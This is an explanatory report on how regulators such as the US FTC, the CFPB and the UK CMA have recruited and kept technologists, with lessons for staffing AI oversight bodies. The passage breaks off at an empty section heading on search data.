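# How regulators have built in-house technical units, and what this implies for staffing AI oversight

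## Why regulators hire technical staff and what such units must do

A technical unit is a team inside a regulator whose members are hired for their skills in engineering, data, modelling or science rather than in law or policy. Bank supervisors were building such teams in the 1990s. Competition and consumer protection agencies followed in the 2010s, and since 2023 governments have set up bodies to test or regulate advanced AI, which need many of the same specialists. In March 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a statement in which 24 competition authorities, including the FTC, pledged to strengthen their technical capacity.

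The units are mostly small. When the FTC founded its Office of Technology in 2023, it planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double its number of technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. Technologists here are employees with a background in software, data, design or security who advise on cases and rules. Hunt, who founded the data unit of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, put its size at almost 50 people in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022).

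These teams exist because a firm knows far more about its product than the agency that oversees it. A bank can compare the outcome of every loan it has made with what its model predicted, while its regulator sees what the bank files. An online shop can test many screen layouts on its customers and keep the one that makes them spend the most, while an outsider sees only the layout it kept. Hunt argues that large data sets, machine learning and constant testing have widened this gap in knowledge. Hunt also thinks that a regulator's specialists need not be far behind technology companies in method, but that they lack knowledge of the particular firm and market. If that is right, hiring good specialists will not close the gap unless they also get the firm's data.

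An agency without technical staff still receives technical advice, much of it from the firms it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that this advice is entangled with the firms' self-interest. The danger is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes "information capture", in which firms overwhelm an agency with complex material or give it a selection that favours them, and the agency relies solely on the firms' data because it cannot verify that data.

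Much of the daily work is more routine. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a guide by four former chief technologists and science advisers of US agencies, describes helping to draft a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence), read what comes back and design a remedy. A lawyer who asks a company for "all records of user tracking" may receive a million pages, while someone who has run a tracking system can ask for the right table.

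### Four ways to get expertise

A regulator can employ specialists, share them with other agencies, borrow them from universities or contractors, or delegate technical checks to the regulated firms or to outside bodies. Most regulators combine these approaches.

Employees carry what they learn about an industry from one case to the next, but the agency has to compete for them with firms that pay more. The FTC has judged them worth the expense. According to Future of Life Institute's *Office of Technology*, the agency explained in its budget request for 2025 that the purpose of expanding its technical staff was to rely less on outside consultants and build institutional knowledge.

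Sharing technical staff lets several agencies draw on a scarce group of people, though the agencies then have to compete for their time. The case for sharing is strongest where public bodies would otherwise bid against one another for staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes this in the European Union, where EU institutions and member states are recruiting for AI oversight at the same time. Code is easier to share than staff because, as Hunt points out, copying it costs almost nothing.

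Agencies can borrow technical expertise quickly. Nguyen and colleagues list staff loans from other agencies, talent exchanges, consulting agreements and academics who may include an agency's question in their own research. But the knowledge leaves with the person, and von Knebel warns that an agency that borrows without building its own capacity may end up more dependent than before. It can also lose track of whom it relies on. In September 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 22 of 23 agencies had partial or no data on the contractors in their cybersecurity workforce.

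When a regulator delegates checks, the people who know the product best do them, and those people usually work for the firm. Boeing's engineers, for example, certified parts of its aircraft for the US aviation regulator. Some proposals would instead delegate the checks to independent private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this in AI, but it does not treat hiring experts as a problem unique to government, because any body that governs AI would face it. Delegating to private bodies would therefore shift the staffing problem to them, though their pay rules might be looser.

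Agencies can also increase the supply of expertise. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), which compares US regulators of gene therapy and of autonomous vehicles, found that they used their own resources to build expertise in outside organisations. The study calls these practices "convening" and "seeding".

### Three tasks and a fourth test

A technical unit has to recruit specialists, retain them, and gain access to what the firms know. Recruits need both technical skill and the ability to work with lawyers, a combination Hunt found hard to hire. Retention depends partly on the work itself because, in Hunt's experience, technologists mostly identify with their own discipline and do not expect a career in competition policy.

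Access takes several legal forms. An information power lets a regulator compel a firm to hand over data, documents or explanations. The EU's AI Act lets authorities demand the documentation and data sets of high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, their source code. Voluntary access depends on the firm's agreement, which the firm can narrow or withdraw. Bank supervisors, who monitor firms continuously instead of waiting for a suspected breach, go further and post resident examiners, employees who normally work inside the bank. Access also helps regulators recruit. Hunt lists data that no other organisation can get as one of the job's attractions.

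The fourth test is whether a unit's findings changed what the regulator did, for example by leading it to open or drop a case, rewrite a rule, or make a bank hold more capital. Hunt says that a small amount of technical help significantly changed the direction of several cases, and rates such advice as the unit's best return per person. Few agencies measure this. A GAO summary, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *Financial Technology*, found that the innovation offices of some US financial regulators had no performance goals or measures. The evidence on this test therefore has to come from the records of individual cases.

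### The ordinary obstacles

Civil services pay by grade and seniority, up to a ceiling. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) sets the ceiling on most ordinary federal salaries in the United States at $197,200 for 2026. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), the last three of the ten steps in grade 15 all pay that amount. Without the ceiling, the regular increments would raise pay at the tenth step to about $209,000.

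The distance from industry is much larger in AI. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical staff, converted to dollars:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models | $200,000 to $340,000 |
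| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, some above $724,000 |

The company figures leave out shares and come from websites where employees report their own salaries, so they are less precise than the official scales, but errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two public bodies also differ from each other. The British range starts above the top of the European one, which suggests that part of the problem comes from rules a government could change. Some US financial regulators are already legally exempt from the ordinary pay scale, under an arrangement known as pay parity.

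Hiring is also slow. The average US federal appointment took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, MeriTalk reported, and the Office of Personnel Management has since told agencies to get below 80 days. Part of the delay comes from rules on eligibility and public vacancy notices, which the Congressional Research Service describes. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that posts requiring a security clearance take even longer, and that applicants need inside knowledge of how federal hiring works. Agencies can use an expedited route for some jobs. Nearly 33% of federal job notices that asked for AI skills used one, compared with 17% of notices for other technical jobs.

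Nationality also limits whom regulators can hire. Congress has repeatedly included a citizenship requirement for employees paid from appropriated funds in its spending acts, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the US Code. In the EU, Gardhouse and colleagues cite reporting that pressure to balance posts among member states, along with slow procedures, has made it harder for the AI Office to fill vacancies, including leadership roles.

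Conflict-of-interest rules come last in the hiring process and can undo the earlier work. A regulator may require a recruit to sell shares in the firms it oversees, which is hard on someone whose savings are in company stock. It may also keep the recruit off cases about a former employer, even though knowledge of that company is what makes the recruit valuable. Many regulators also bar former officials from working for regulated firms for a time after they leave. This cooling-off period guards against the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulator and industry, but von Knebel notes that it may put off good candidates by narrowing their later careers.

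### The arithmetic of staffing

Recruiting and retaining are tied together by a simple sum. Suppose a unit keeps a constant size and its people stay five years on average. Then a fifth of them leave each year, and the unit must hire that many to stand still. In general, in a steady state:

headcount = hires per year × average years of stay

A 50-person unit whose staff stay five years on average needs to hire 10 people a year. If the average stay falls to two years, it needs to hire 25. If it still hires only 10, it will shrink towards 20 people.

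Shorter stays mean more hiring, more empty posts and more staff who are still learning the job. In a unit of 50, five-year stays lead to 10 departures a year, and two-year stays lead to 25. If each replacement takes 101 days and the search starts when the post falls vacant, about three posts are empty at any time with five-year stays and about seven with two-year stays. If newcomers need six months to become useful, the number still learning at any time rises from five to 12 or 13, a quarter of the unit, and experienced colleagues have to spend time teaching them.

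An average stay of two years is realistic, since the US Tech Force, a scheme that Brookings describes, brings specialists into federal agencies for that long. Such schemes avoid the problem of the lack of career progression, but a unit staffed entirely this way would have to replace half its people every year. Efforts to retain staff reduce hiring most when stays are short. If the average stay rises from two years to three, the unit of 50 needs about eight fewer hires a year, while a rise from five to six reduces hiring by fewer than two.

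All this assumes that the agency is allowed to replace those who leave. In 2025 about 317,000 people left the US federal government and about 68,000 joined, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals*, and the personnel agency had aimed for one hire for every four departures. At that ratio the unit of 50 with five-year stays would shrink to about 42 within a year. Departures are also not spread evenly across staff. Brookings points out that AI specialists hired in 2024 were often still on probation, and so among the easiest to dismiss. MeriTalk reported in March 2026 that GAO had counted 63 AI-related staff losses in the US tax agency's research and analytics group alone. A single departure can badly damage a small unit with a key-person dependency, meaning that its knowledge of a subject rests on one or two people.

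### The objection about deference to experts

Some critics worry more that governments will defer too much to technical experts than that they will fail to hire them. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, argues that US officials had handed the leadership of AI policy to technologists and crowded out other kinds of knowledge. The main example is a task force on a national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required all 12 of its leaders to be technical experts. The case for the resource rested on the economic claim that the cost of computing kept newcomers out of AI, but Mittelsteadt counts only two paragraphs on that problem in a 104-page report, most of which dealt with the resource's design. The same worry applies to regulators, because whether a risk is acceptable or a practice unfair is a legal and political judgment, and technical skill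 gives nobody special authority to make it.

The usual reply is that technologists only advise the people who make decisions. The FTC said its new staff would "translate complex systems" and work with attorneys. Hunt's unit answered to the chief economist and was not responsible for policy. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes also picture an agency's lawyers and AI engineers working side by side. Nay and Paredes, though, work for an AI company and want regulation that accommodates the technology.

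This reply is sound but incomplete, and Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, accepts that most government bodies have too little technical capacity. When nobody else at an agency can question the technologists' advice, that advice comes close to being a decision. Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) lists technical opacity among the threats to agencies' legitimacy. The division of labour therefore works only if the lawyers and agency heads learn enough to challenge the advice and the technologists can explain it.

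### What kinds of evidence exist

Founders' accounts, such as Hunt's, are the best source on how a unit works from day to day, and founders can be candid about mistakes. But founders also have a reputation at stake, and they tend to write early. Hunt's paper appeared a little over three years after the unit's launch, while the unit was still growing, which is too soon to observe whether people stay for five years.

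Inspectors' reports come from outsiders with access to files. But auditors can only check some things, often planning, and an agency could follow every recommended planning practice and still miss a failing bank. When GAO reviewed the technology skills of five US financial regulators, FedScoop reported, it compared them with recommended practices for workforce planning and advised all five to collect data on their staff's skills.

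Legislative inquiries can compel testimony and internal e-mails, so they often show what engineers said and who overruled them. But legislators open these inquiries after a disaster, when they are looking to assign blame and already know the outcome.

Statistical studies cover more agencies but usually measure something only related to the question. CGAP's *Innovation Requires New Skills* counted regulators' job advertisements from August 2021 to May 2025, but warned that the data did not show whether the posts were filled or whether the same notice had appeared repeatedly. Brookings found that just under 3% of federal technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI, but this figure has the same limit. Even a simple count can be hard to find. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast estimated that "20, maybe" US state attorneys general have in-house technical staff.

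Failures also attract far more investigation than successes. A crash or a bank collapse produces thousands of pages of sworn evidence, whereas a unit that persuades a bank to drop a bad model may leave only an unpublished memo. Extensive documentation of a failed arrangement is therefore poor evidence that the alternatives work better.

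## Technologists at the US Federal Trade Commission and the consumer finance bureau

For most of its history the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sought outside technical help when a case required it. In the 1930s, when false advertising spread on the radio, its staff collected scripts and product samples and asked other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, for scientific opinions. The FTC gave this example in *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, the February 2023 post announcing its Office of Technology. It argued that it could no longer rely on finding experts case by case, because too many cases now raised technical questions.

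### Twelve years of small teams

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, became the FTC's first chief technologist in January 2011. Several successors, including Steven Bellovin, Latanya Sweeney and Lorrie Cranor, also came from universities and stayed for about a year. This let the agency recruit leading researchers without offering them permanent jobs. But investigations often outlast an academic's leave, so a chief technologist could easily be gone before a case ended.

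Small units lower in the agency provided some continuity. The consumer protection bureau had a mobile technology unit in the early 2010s and replaced it in 2015 with an Office of Technology Research and Investigation. Technologists also worked in the privacy division and, later, in a technology division of the competition bureau. Public headcounts for these units are hard to find, but the units were a very small part of the agency, which had between 1,100 and 1,160 full-time equivalents from 2010 to 2019, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026).

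By January 2020, the chief technologist's position was vacant, according to the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020). Some technical work continued elsewhere in the agency. Erie Meyer, for example, worked on consumer protection and competition cases as a technologist for Commissioner Rohit Chopra.

Meyer became chief technologist in 2021 under a new chair, Lina Khan, and the FTC put out an open call for technologists, researchers, engineers and content strategists. Digiday's *Now hiring* reported that the agency wanted people who knew advertising technology, AI and social media, and planned to put them in small teams with its lawyers. Meyer aimed the appeal at people who were tired of running tests to make advertisements more effective.

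The Office of Technology brought these efforts together under Stephanie Nguyen. Khan made her permanent chief technology officer in June 2024, after a year in an acting role (Bennet, 2024, *Stephanie Nguyen Becomes Full-Time Federal Trade Commission CTO*). Popular Science reported that the FTC planned to double its number of technologists, which implies growth from about a dozen to about two dozen. The FTC's staffing history records 1,119 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2022 and 1,217 in 2023, so technologists would have gone from about 1% of the staff to about 2% if the agency filled all the posts.

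The agencies seem to have found applicants easily. In a podcast interview, *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), Meyer recalls getting about a thousand applications for every technologist job she advertised. Edelson, a former chief technologist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks government need not match industry pay because it offers a different kind of work. She points out that many technologists already accept less money to work in universities. These are recruiters' recollections, and a thousand applicants may include few good ones. The agencies were looking for people who understood online advertising, security and product design. Specialists in training the largest AI models are much scarcer, so the same appeal might not work as well on them.

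### What technologists do in an investigation

Technologists can start cases as well as help with them. Meyer required her team to propose new cases regularly because she thought enforcement offices too often pursued problems that a staff member's friend had run into. People who build software are used to asking how a site produced what they see on screen, and they can investigate by changing how they use the site.

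Once a case is open, much of the work is finding out what records exist. A company under investigation may offer a sample of data that it chose itself. Meyer's rule was that "sampling is for ice cream", and her teams asked for all the data. A company may also say that it does not have the records, sometimes through an expensive lawyer who used to run the agency. A technologist can respond by asking which version-control system the company uses. This software stores each past state of a program's code, and engineers may save their work to it several times a day. Edelson adds that companies normally keep logs for months or years showing which code was running and when. She thinks data almost certainly exist to answer any factual question a regulator has about a technical system.

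In one case that Meyer describes without naming the agency, the fine depended partly on how many people had seen a certain web page. The lawyers believed that nobody, including the company, could know. Meyer opened the developer tools in an ordinary browser and showed the lawyers the code the company was using to count its visitors, so the agency could then ask for the count. This took no advanced skill, but someone with a technical background had to be present at the time. An expert hired later to testify at trial would have arrived too late to help with the request.

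The influence on remedies is easier to trace, because the FTC publishes its orders. In October 2022 it took action against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive over security failures that exposed the data of 2.5 million people. The FTC alleged that an intruder had used an executive's reused password to enter the company's code repository and had found further credentials there. The order required a login method that resists phishing, in which attackers lure people to a fake site to steal their credentials. This was more specific than a general requirement to maintain reasonable security. Many common forms of two-step login do not resist phishing, because if an employee types a code from a text message into a fake site, the attacker can enter it on the real one within seconds. A hardware key that checks the site's address will not respond to the fake site.

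In separate orders, the FTC also required Drizly and the education company Chegg to publish and follow a schedule for deleting personal data. Deletion limits what the next intruder can steal, and a published schedule gives the agency a specific promise to check. Meyer had argued for such remedies in 2021, because a company that complies by "papering over questionable conduct" has not changed anything.

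The FTC credits its technologists with helping to shape these requirements. It had an interest in saying so, since it employed them and was advertising for more at the time, and its lawyers might have arrived at similar terms on their own. Still, the requirements are technically detailed enough to make the claim plausible. Both orders became final in January 2023, a few weeks before the FTC announced the new office, so any influence technologists had came from the dozen or so already there.

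Less is known about the larger team's effect. In a farewell post published by the FTC, the office's departing leaders described the office as a first in the agency's 110 years and praised colleagues for doing much with few resources. They did not separate the office's contribution from that of the lawyers, economists and investigators on the same projects.

### Access by legal order

All of these methods work without a company's voluntary cooperation. In an investigation, the FTC can issue subpoenas and similar demands and ask a court to enforce them. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to answer questions for an industry study, even if it does not suspect any of them of breaking the law.

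One such study concerns pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that administer drug coverage for insurers and employers. The study's first report, in July 2024, found that the six largest managers handled nearly 95% of US prescriptions, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. A second, in January 2025, documented large markups on specialty generic drugs, including some for cancer and HIV. The study continued under the next administration, so the FTC kept this form of access after a change of leadership.

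An agency's legal powers may bring in more data than it can handle. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, sent to Congress in May 2025, the FTC reported that its own servers were inadequate for current investigations and that its data were growing by 15% a year. It asked for $3.2 million for storage and computing. The inspector general reported that the agency later won a $14.6 million federal grant to build a data analysis system. Edelson found a similar problem at the Justice Department. She had expected to advise on policy, but the antitrust division lacked the systems for the cases it wanted to bring, in agriculture as much as in technology, and she ended up helping to write a modernisation plan.

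### The FTC under new leadership

After the change of administration in January 2025, the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, set out to shrink the agency. He told Congress in May that Khan had hired more people than the FTC could afford, and that it could do its job with about 1,100 employees because it was moving away from writing rules. Godoy of Reuters reported that 94 had left by then and 1,221 remained. The agency had dismissed a few probationary staff and was offering buyouts to others.

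The budget record supports part of Ferguson's argument. The FTC's appropriation rose by nearly 40% between fiscal 2020 and 2023, and the agency hired about 175 people. Congress then cut the budget by 1% and provided no money to cover a 5.2% federal pay rise. The FTC therefore had more staff than it could comfortably pay for, but nothing in these figures suggests that the technologists, about 2% of its staff, were the cause.

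About 250 people left in fiscal 2025, nearly double the usual number and almost one in five of a staff of roughly 1,290. If that rate continued, the average stay would fall from around ten years to around five. Full-time equivalents fell less, from 1,292 in fiscal 2024 to 1,225 in 2025, because they still count people who left midway for the part of the year they worked.

The Office of Technology survived, and in October 2025 Meyer said it still had a team, including technologists hired under the previous administration. In May 2026 the FTC still listed Ian Mason among its leaders as acting chief technology officer. Nguyen had also been acting chief for a year, so an acting head is not in itself a sign of neglect. The FTC still describes the office's work much as it did in 2023: supporting investigations, advising on policy and research, and consulting outside experts.

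How many technologists remained in late 2026 is unclear, because the FTC's budget tables do not list their office separately. If they left at the same rate as everyone else in fiscal 2025, a team of 24 would have fallen to about 19. The true number could well be lower. By June 2026 the agency was trying to grow again, asking for 1,183 posts, up from 1,100 a year earlier, but it did not name technologists among the staff it wanted. When it resumed hiring in September 2025, it advertised for attorneys, paralegals and statisticians, and in June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that it needed more money partly to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals.

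The same leadership has a financial reason to value in-house expertise. Ferguson complained that outside expert witnesses could cost up to $30 million in a single case. The FTC has been using its own experts more, and its competition bureau used them in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025. The inspector general does not say how many of those experts were technologists rather than economists.

### The consumer finance bureau's technologists

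The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), set up in 2010 after the financial crisis, started its technologist programme in 2022. Chopra had moved there from the FTC as director, and Meyer followed as chief technologist. The bureau sought designers and product managers as well as data scientists and engineers. Meyer explained in American Banker's *How to hire chief data, AI officers* (2024) that different technical skills are needed for "dark patterns", screen designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. Several enforcement agencies recruited from a shared pool of candidates whose skills technologists had already vetted.

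Context reported that the team studied banks' customer service chatbots and whether consumers got clear information about how AI tools made decisions on mortgages and student loans. Its larger subject was technology companies' move into payments and lending. The CFPB supervises companies as well as enforcing the law, and in December 2024 it declared that it had authority to supervise Google's payment service. Google sued, calling the decision government overreach.

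President Trump dismissed Chopra on 1 February 2025. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over about a week later and on 10 February ordered employees not to do any work, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Consumer Financial Protection Bureau CFPB* (2026), a chronology by a group critical of the administration. On the evening of 13 February more than 100 employees received dismissal e-mails. Some were locked out of their computers before they knew they had lost their jobs.

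Around 20 of them were technologists. Context reported up to 20, The Verge around 20, and The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, over 20. Meyer, who had resigned on 7 February, said this was all or very nearly all of the team, but lockouts made an exact count impossible. The bureau had about 1,700 employees, so technologists were slightly more than 1% of its staff.

The e-mails went to people on term appointments, which federal agencies use for jobs expected to last one to four years. American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* (2025) found that Chopra had hired most of them. An earlier round of dismissals had removed more than 70 probationary employees, including many enforcement lawyers. The new leadership therefore began with the people who had the weakest job protection, and the way the bureau had hired its technologists put them in that group.

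### The court cases

The employees' union sued, and the courts have issued conflicting rulings since. A judge temporarily halted further dismissals on 14 February 2025. In March, when officials planned to remove up to 90% of the staff, the trial court issued an injunction against mass terminations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). After an appeals court loosened that order, the bureau tried again to lay off staff. Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked that attempt too, writing that officials seemed to have dressed their layoff plan "in new clothes", according to KUOW's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*.

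In August 2025 a three-judge appeals panel ruled two to one for Vought. The full appeals court cancelled that ruling in December and agreed to rehear the case, according to American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case*. While the case was pending, the bureau asked the court to let it cut its staff from 1,174 to 556. On 19 June 2026 the court refused to allow the cuts immediately but sent the new plan back to Jackson to consider, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). The order left open how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026). In a separate case in Oregon, a judge ruled in September 2026 that the bureau's head could not refuse to replenish its funding. The administration had already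 suspended that policy, which Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* describes as having almost shut the bureau.

These rulings saved jobs but did not restore the team's work. By October 2025, after several rounds of dismissal and reinstatement, the CFPB still had technologists, but Meyer's understanding from court records was that the bureau was not letting them do work such as supervising large technology companies in finance. A headcount would therefore have overstated the bureau's technical capacity. The bureau as a whole also shrank by almost a third in roughly a year, from about 1,700 people to 1,174, even though courts blocked mass layoffs for much of that time. No published figure shows how many of the remaining staff are technologists.

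### The case for the cuts and the case against

The White House called the CFPB a "woke, weaponised arm of the bureaucracy", and some financial companies had long accused it of overreach. The e-mails dismissing the technologists cited only the president's order on reducing the federal workforce. The bureau's later priorities come closer to explaining the dismissals. Its new leadership wanted to concentrate on banks and mortgage fraud and spend less effort on digital payments and peer-to-peer lending, so it had less need for staff who understood payment apps.

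Opponents of the dismissals predicted that companies would find it easier to get away with deceptive designs and opaque lending decisions. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Elon Musk, who was leading the federal workforce cuts, planned to offer payments through his company X, in a market that the CFPB oversees. Most of these critics were former staff or campaigners, and they made their predictions within days of the dismissals. Context noted that the bureau had won multimillion-dollar orders against payment companies since it began hiring technologists, but the bureau did the same kind of work before 2022, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the technologists made a difference.

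The warnings about lost knowledge are better supported. Axios' *Former CFPB official warns 12 years of critical records at risk* (2025) reported that Meyer told a federal court that 12 years of records, including consumer complaints and data on large banks, could be "irretrievably lost". That may not have happened, but the bureau also cancelled 150 contracts within about a week, including some with expert witnesses due to testify in cases heading for trial. It lost its employees and its outside experts at almost the same time, so having both gave it no protection.

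### Why the FTC's office lasted longer

The terms of employment explain part of the difference. The CFPB's technologists were on term appointments, so they could be removed quickly, and since the programme was only about three years old, none of them had been there long enough to become hard to replace. But these terms mainly determined who was removed first. The new leadership also wanted to remove most of the permanent staff, but the courts stopped it.

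Nor does association with the previous leadership explain much about why the consumer finance bureau's unit was cut. The FTC's office survived, even though Khan founded it and its technologists had worked on cases against the same large companies.

The larger difference is that Ferguson wanted the FTC to keep working, while the CFPB's new leadership was trying to cut the bureau to a fraction of its size. The FTC continued its lawsuits against Meta and Amazon, and Ferguson made children's safety online a priority. Congress also gave the agency new technical duties. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours from a request to remove intimate images published without consent, and the FTC has to build a secure system to receive complaints and store highly sensitive evidence. The FTC estimated the first-year cost at $10 million, including 19 staff, and Congress later ordered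 it to spend at least that much. An agency with these duties needs some technical staff, whoever runs it.

The FTC's chief technologist post was vacant in early 2020, but by 2021 the agency was recruiting again, and by 2023 it was planning to double its team. It could do this partly because the research office and the technologists in the legal divisions had stayed, and the agency credited them in its 2023 announcement with making the new office possible. A future CFPB director who wanted to rebuild would have less to start from, unless the technologists whom the courts kept on the payroll are still there.

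## The UK Competition and Markets Authority's data unit

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law in the UK and reviews mergers. Its economists usually handled the technical questions in its cases until February 2019, when it launched a Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit. The unit grew larger than the teams at the FTC or the consumer finance bureau. Its founder, Stefan Hunt, published an unusually detailed account of its methods in June 2022, while he was still running it. Outsiders have written little about the unit, so his account is the main source, but parts of it can be checked against the CMA's decisions and staffing figures.

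### Recruiting many people at once

The first recruitment notice (CMA, 2018) advertised posts for a director of data science, a head of engineering, a lead technical expert and up to four data scientists together. Applicants had to submit only a CV and a statement of one or two pages. Hunt thought that a campaign with many vacancies attracts more attention, and that a reader who does not fit one job might fit another. People also liked the idea of joining a new team.

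Within six months the unit had 15 data scientists, as Hunt reported on the CMA blog in May 2019. Some were recent postgraduates in mathematics, physics, economics or computer science, and others came from commercial data science. By October the team had 20 data scientists and engineers, according to the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the DaTA Unit* (2019). By June 2022 the unit had almost 50 people, though not all of the growth came from new hiring. The total included specialists in digital forensics, who recover evidence from devices, and in sorting electronic documents, and the CMA already had people with those skills. About 25 members of the unit worked on cases, alongside roughly 100 economists.

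The unit gave applicants coding tests whenever it could, because Hunt had read research suggesting that tests of a job's core tasks best predict how well someone will do it. Its advertisements stressed the public importance of regulating large technology companies and the chance to work with data available only through legal powers. Hunt found hiring "somewhat easier than we expected" and thought the public mission appealed most to people early in their careers.

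The CMA offered its data engineers ordinary pay. In early 2026 its *Lead Data Engineer* notice offered £63,800 to £71,550, plus a pension contribution worth 29% of the starting salary. Its *Data Engineer* notice, for a more junior post, offered £49,400 to £53,200. Both salaries are well below the range that Gardhouse and colleagues found at the UK AI Security Institute. The CMA's success shows that a regulator can hire good data engineers on modest pay, though, like the FTC, it was not looking for people who train the largest AI models. It could also recruit from a wider pool than most US agencies, because the senior post was open to Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and many EU citizens already living there.

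Managers were harder to find. The unit received a very large number of enquiries when it advertised for a director of algorithm assessment and technology insight, but few people combined technical knowledge with leadership experience and the ability to learn competition law. Hunt calls this a "thin labour market". At least some of the unit's leaders had worked at other public bodies. Hunt had been at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. David Dorrell, who joined in February 2019 to help set up the unit, had led data teams at the Ministry of Justice, the National Audit Office and the consultancy Deloitte, according to Government Transformation. A country whose other regulators have no technical units would have fewer such people to recruit.

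### Under the chief economist

Placing the unit under the chief economist saved the cost of setting up a separate directorate. The economists already worked in case teams across the agency, so they could tell the unit which new cases needed its skills. The economists and the unit's staff could also do some of each other's analysis. Hunt thought the arrangement had worked well.

The technologists were not equal partners in casework. There were about four economists for every technologist, so most cases got only a little of the unit's time, and only two or three got more. Many of the technologists were also new to competition law. Hunt concedes that they had limited influence over how a team designed its analysis at the start of a case, when the important choices are made.

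### Five roles

Hunt divides the work of such units into five roles. The first is expert advice to case teams. In an investigation into Meta's use of advertising data, the unit first sent advisers with a general understanding of the technology. It soon realised that the case depended on how Meta's algorithms worked, and assigned a data scientist who had built machine learning systems, including at technology firms. Hunt credits him with opening important lines of inquiry that the team would otherwise have missed. In other cases, technologists in meetings with companies immediately recognised that an explanation was technically misleading.

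The second role is collecting and analysing data. In the first months of the pandemic, the CMA put a complaints form online and received more than 15,000 responses in the busiest week. The unit wrote software to identify the company, product and problem in the free-text answers. The results led to several enforcement cases and let the CMA check whether complaints fell after it intervened. The unit also wrote code to check whether payday lenders' websites linked to a price comparison site, as an earlier CMA order required. The CMA then wrote to the lenders whose sites lacked the link.

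The unit's third role is building software for colleagues. Its portal for merger documents checks the format of each file and prepares it for review. Before the portal, the CMA could handle a few hundred thousand documents in a case. In its review of Nvidia's proposed purchase of the chip designer Arm, the CMA took in more than seven million. The wait between a company's submission and the start of review fell from four days to one.

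The fourth role is behavioural science. A team that grew from three people to six studied how the design of websites and contracts affects customers, for example in cases about automatically renewing antivirus and video game subscriptions. The fifth is research, including looking for new technologies that may cause problems later. In January 2021 the unit published a review of how algorithms can harm competition and consumers. Hunt says several later cases drew on that knowledge, including those on fake reviews at Google and Amazon.

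Hunt rates advice above the unit's other roles for its effect per person, but the best numerical evidence concerns software, because staff can time how long documents take to arrive. The claim that the data scientist changed the direction of the Meta investigation rests on Hunt's judgment, since nobody can rerun the investigation without the data scientist. Hunt is more critical of the unit's longer-term projects. He thought it should have set more demanding targets and shown rough versions of its tools to lawyers and economists sooner.

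### Keeping specialists on work they wanted to do

Hunt had assumed that data scientists and engineers would want to join the teams investigating Google and Facebook because the subject was important. Most did not, because they wanted to write code and work with data, and much of a competition case consists of reading documents, questioning companies and learning how a particular market works.

The CMA responded by creating a technology insight team, and was recruiting for it by October 2019, eight months after the unit's launch. Its members explain how a technology works and what that means for a case. Some had been data scientists or engineers, others came from technology policy, law or economics, and a few already worked at the CMA. They are often the first from the unit to join a case, and they bring in a data scientist or engineer when the case needs one. In April 2023 the CMA advertised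 six more posts on this team and internships of three to six months. It told applicants that part of the attraction was speaking to the engineers who had built the systems under investigation.

Hunt found this team hard to staff too, because few people with enough technical skill wanted to do qualitative work and could quickly grasp law and economics. But the CMA now needed that combination in only a few people, rather than in everyone.

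The need to retain staff also affected which cases the unit took and how closely its specialists worked on them. One of its written criteria for choosing projects was whether the work would interest them. The unit usually avoided embedding specialists in case teams, where they would attend most of the meetings. Embedded staff understand a case more broadly, but they spend less time on their own craft. A data scientist might instead analyse one large data set for a team and skip the rest of the case. The unit also hired project managers, after a data scientist told Hunt that data scientists were bad at managing projects and disliked it. It built its own cloud computing platform so that staff could use current tools without waiting for the IT department.

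Hunt gives no turnover rate, so it is unknown whether these measures kept people in the unit. He says only that "we hope" the focus on each discipline helped. He had reason to worry about retention, because many of his former colleagues in financial regulation had gone to work for large technology companies.

### Four terabytes of search data

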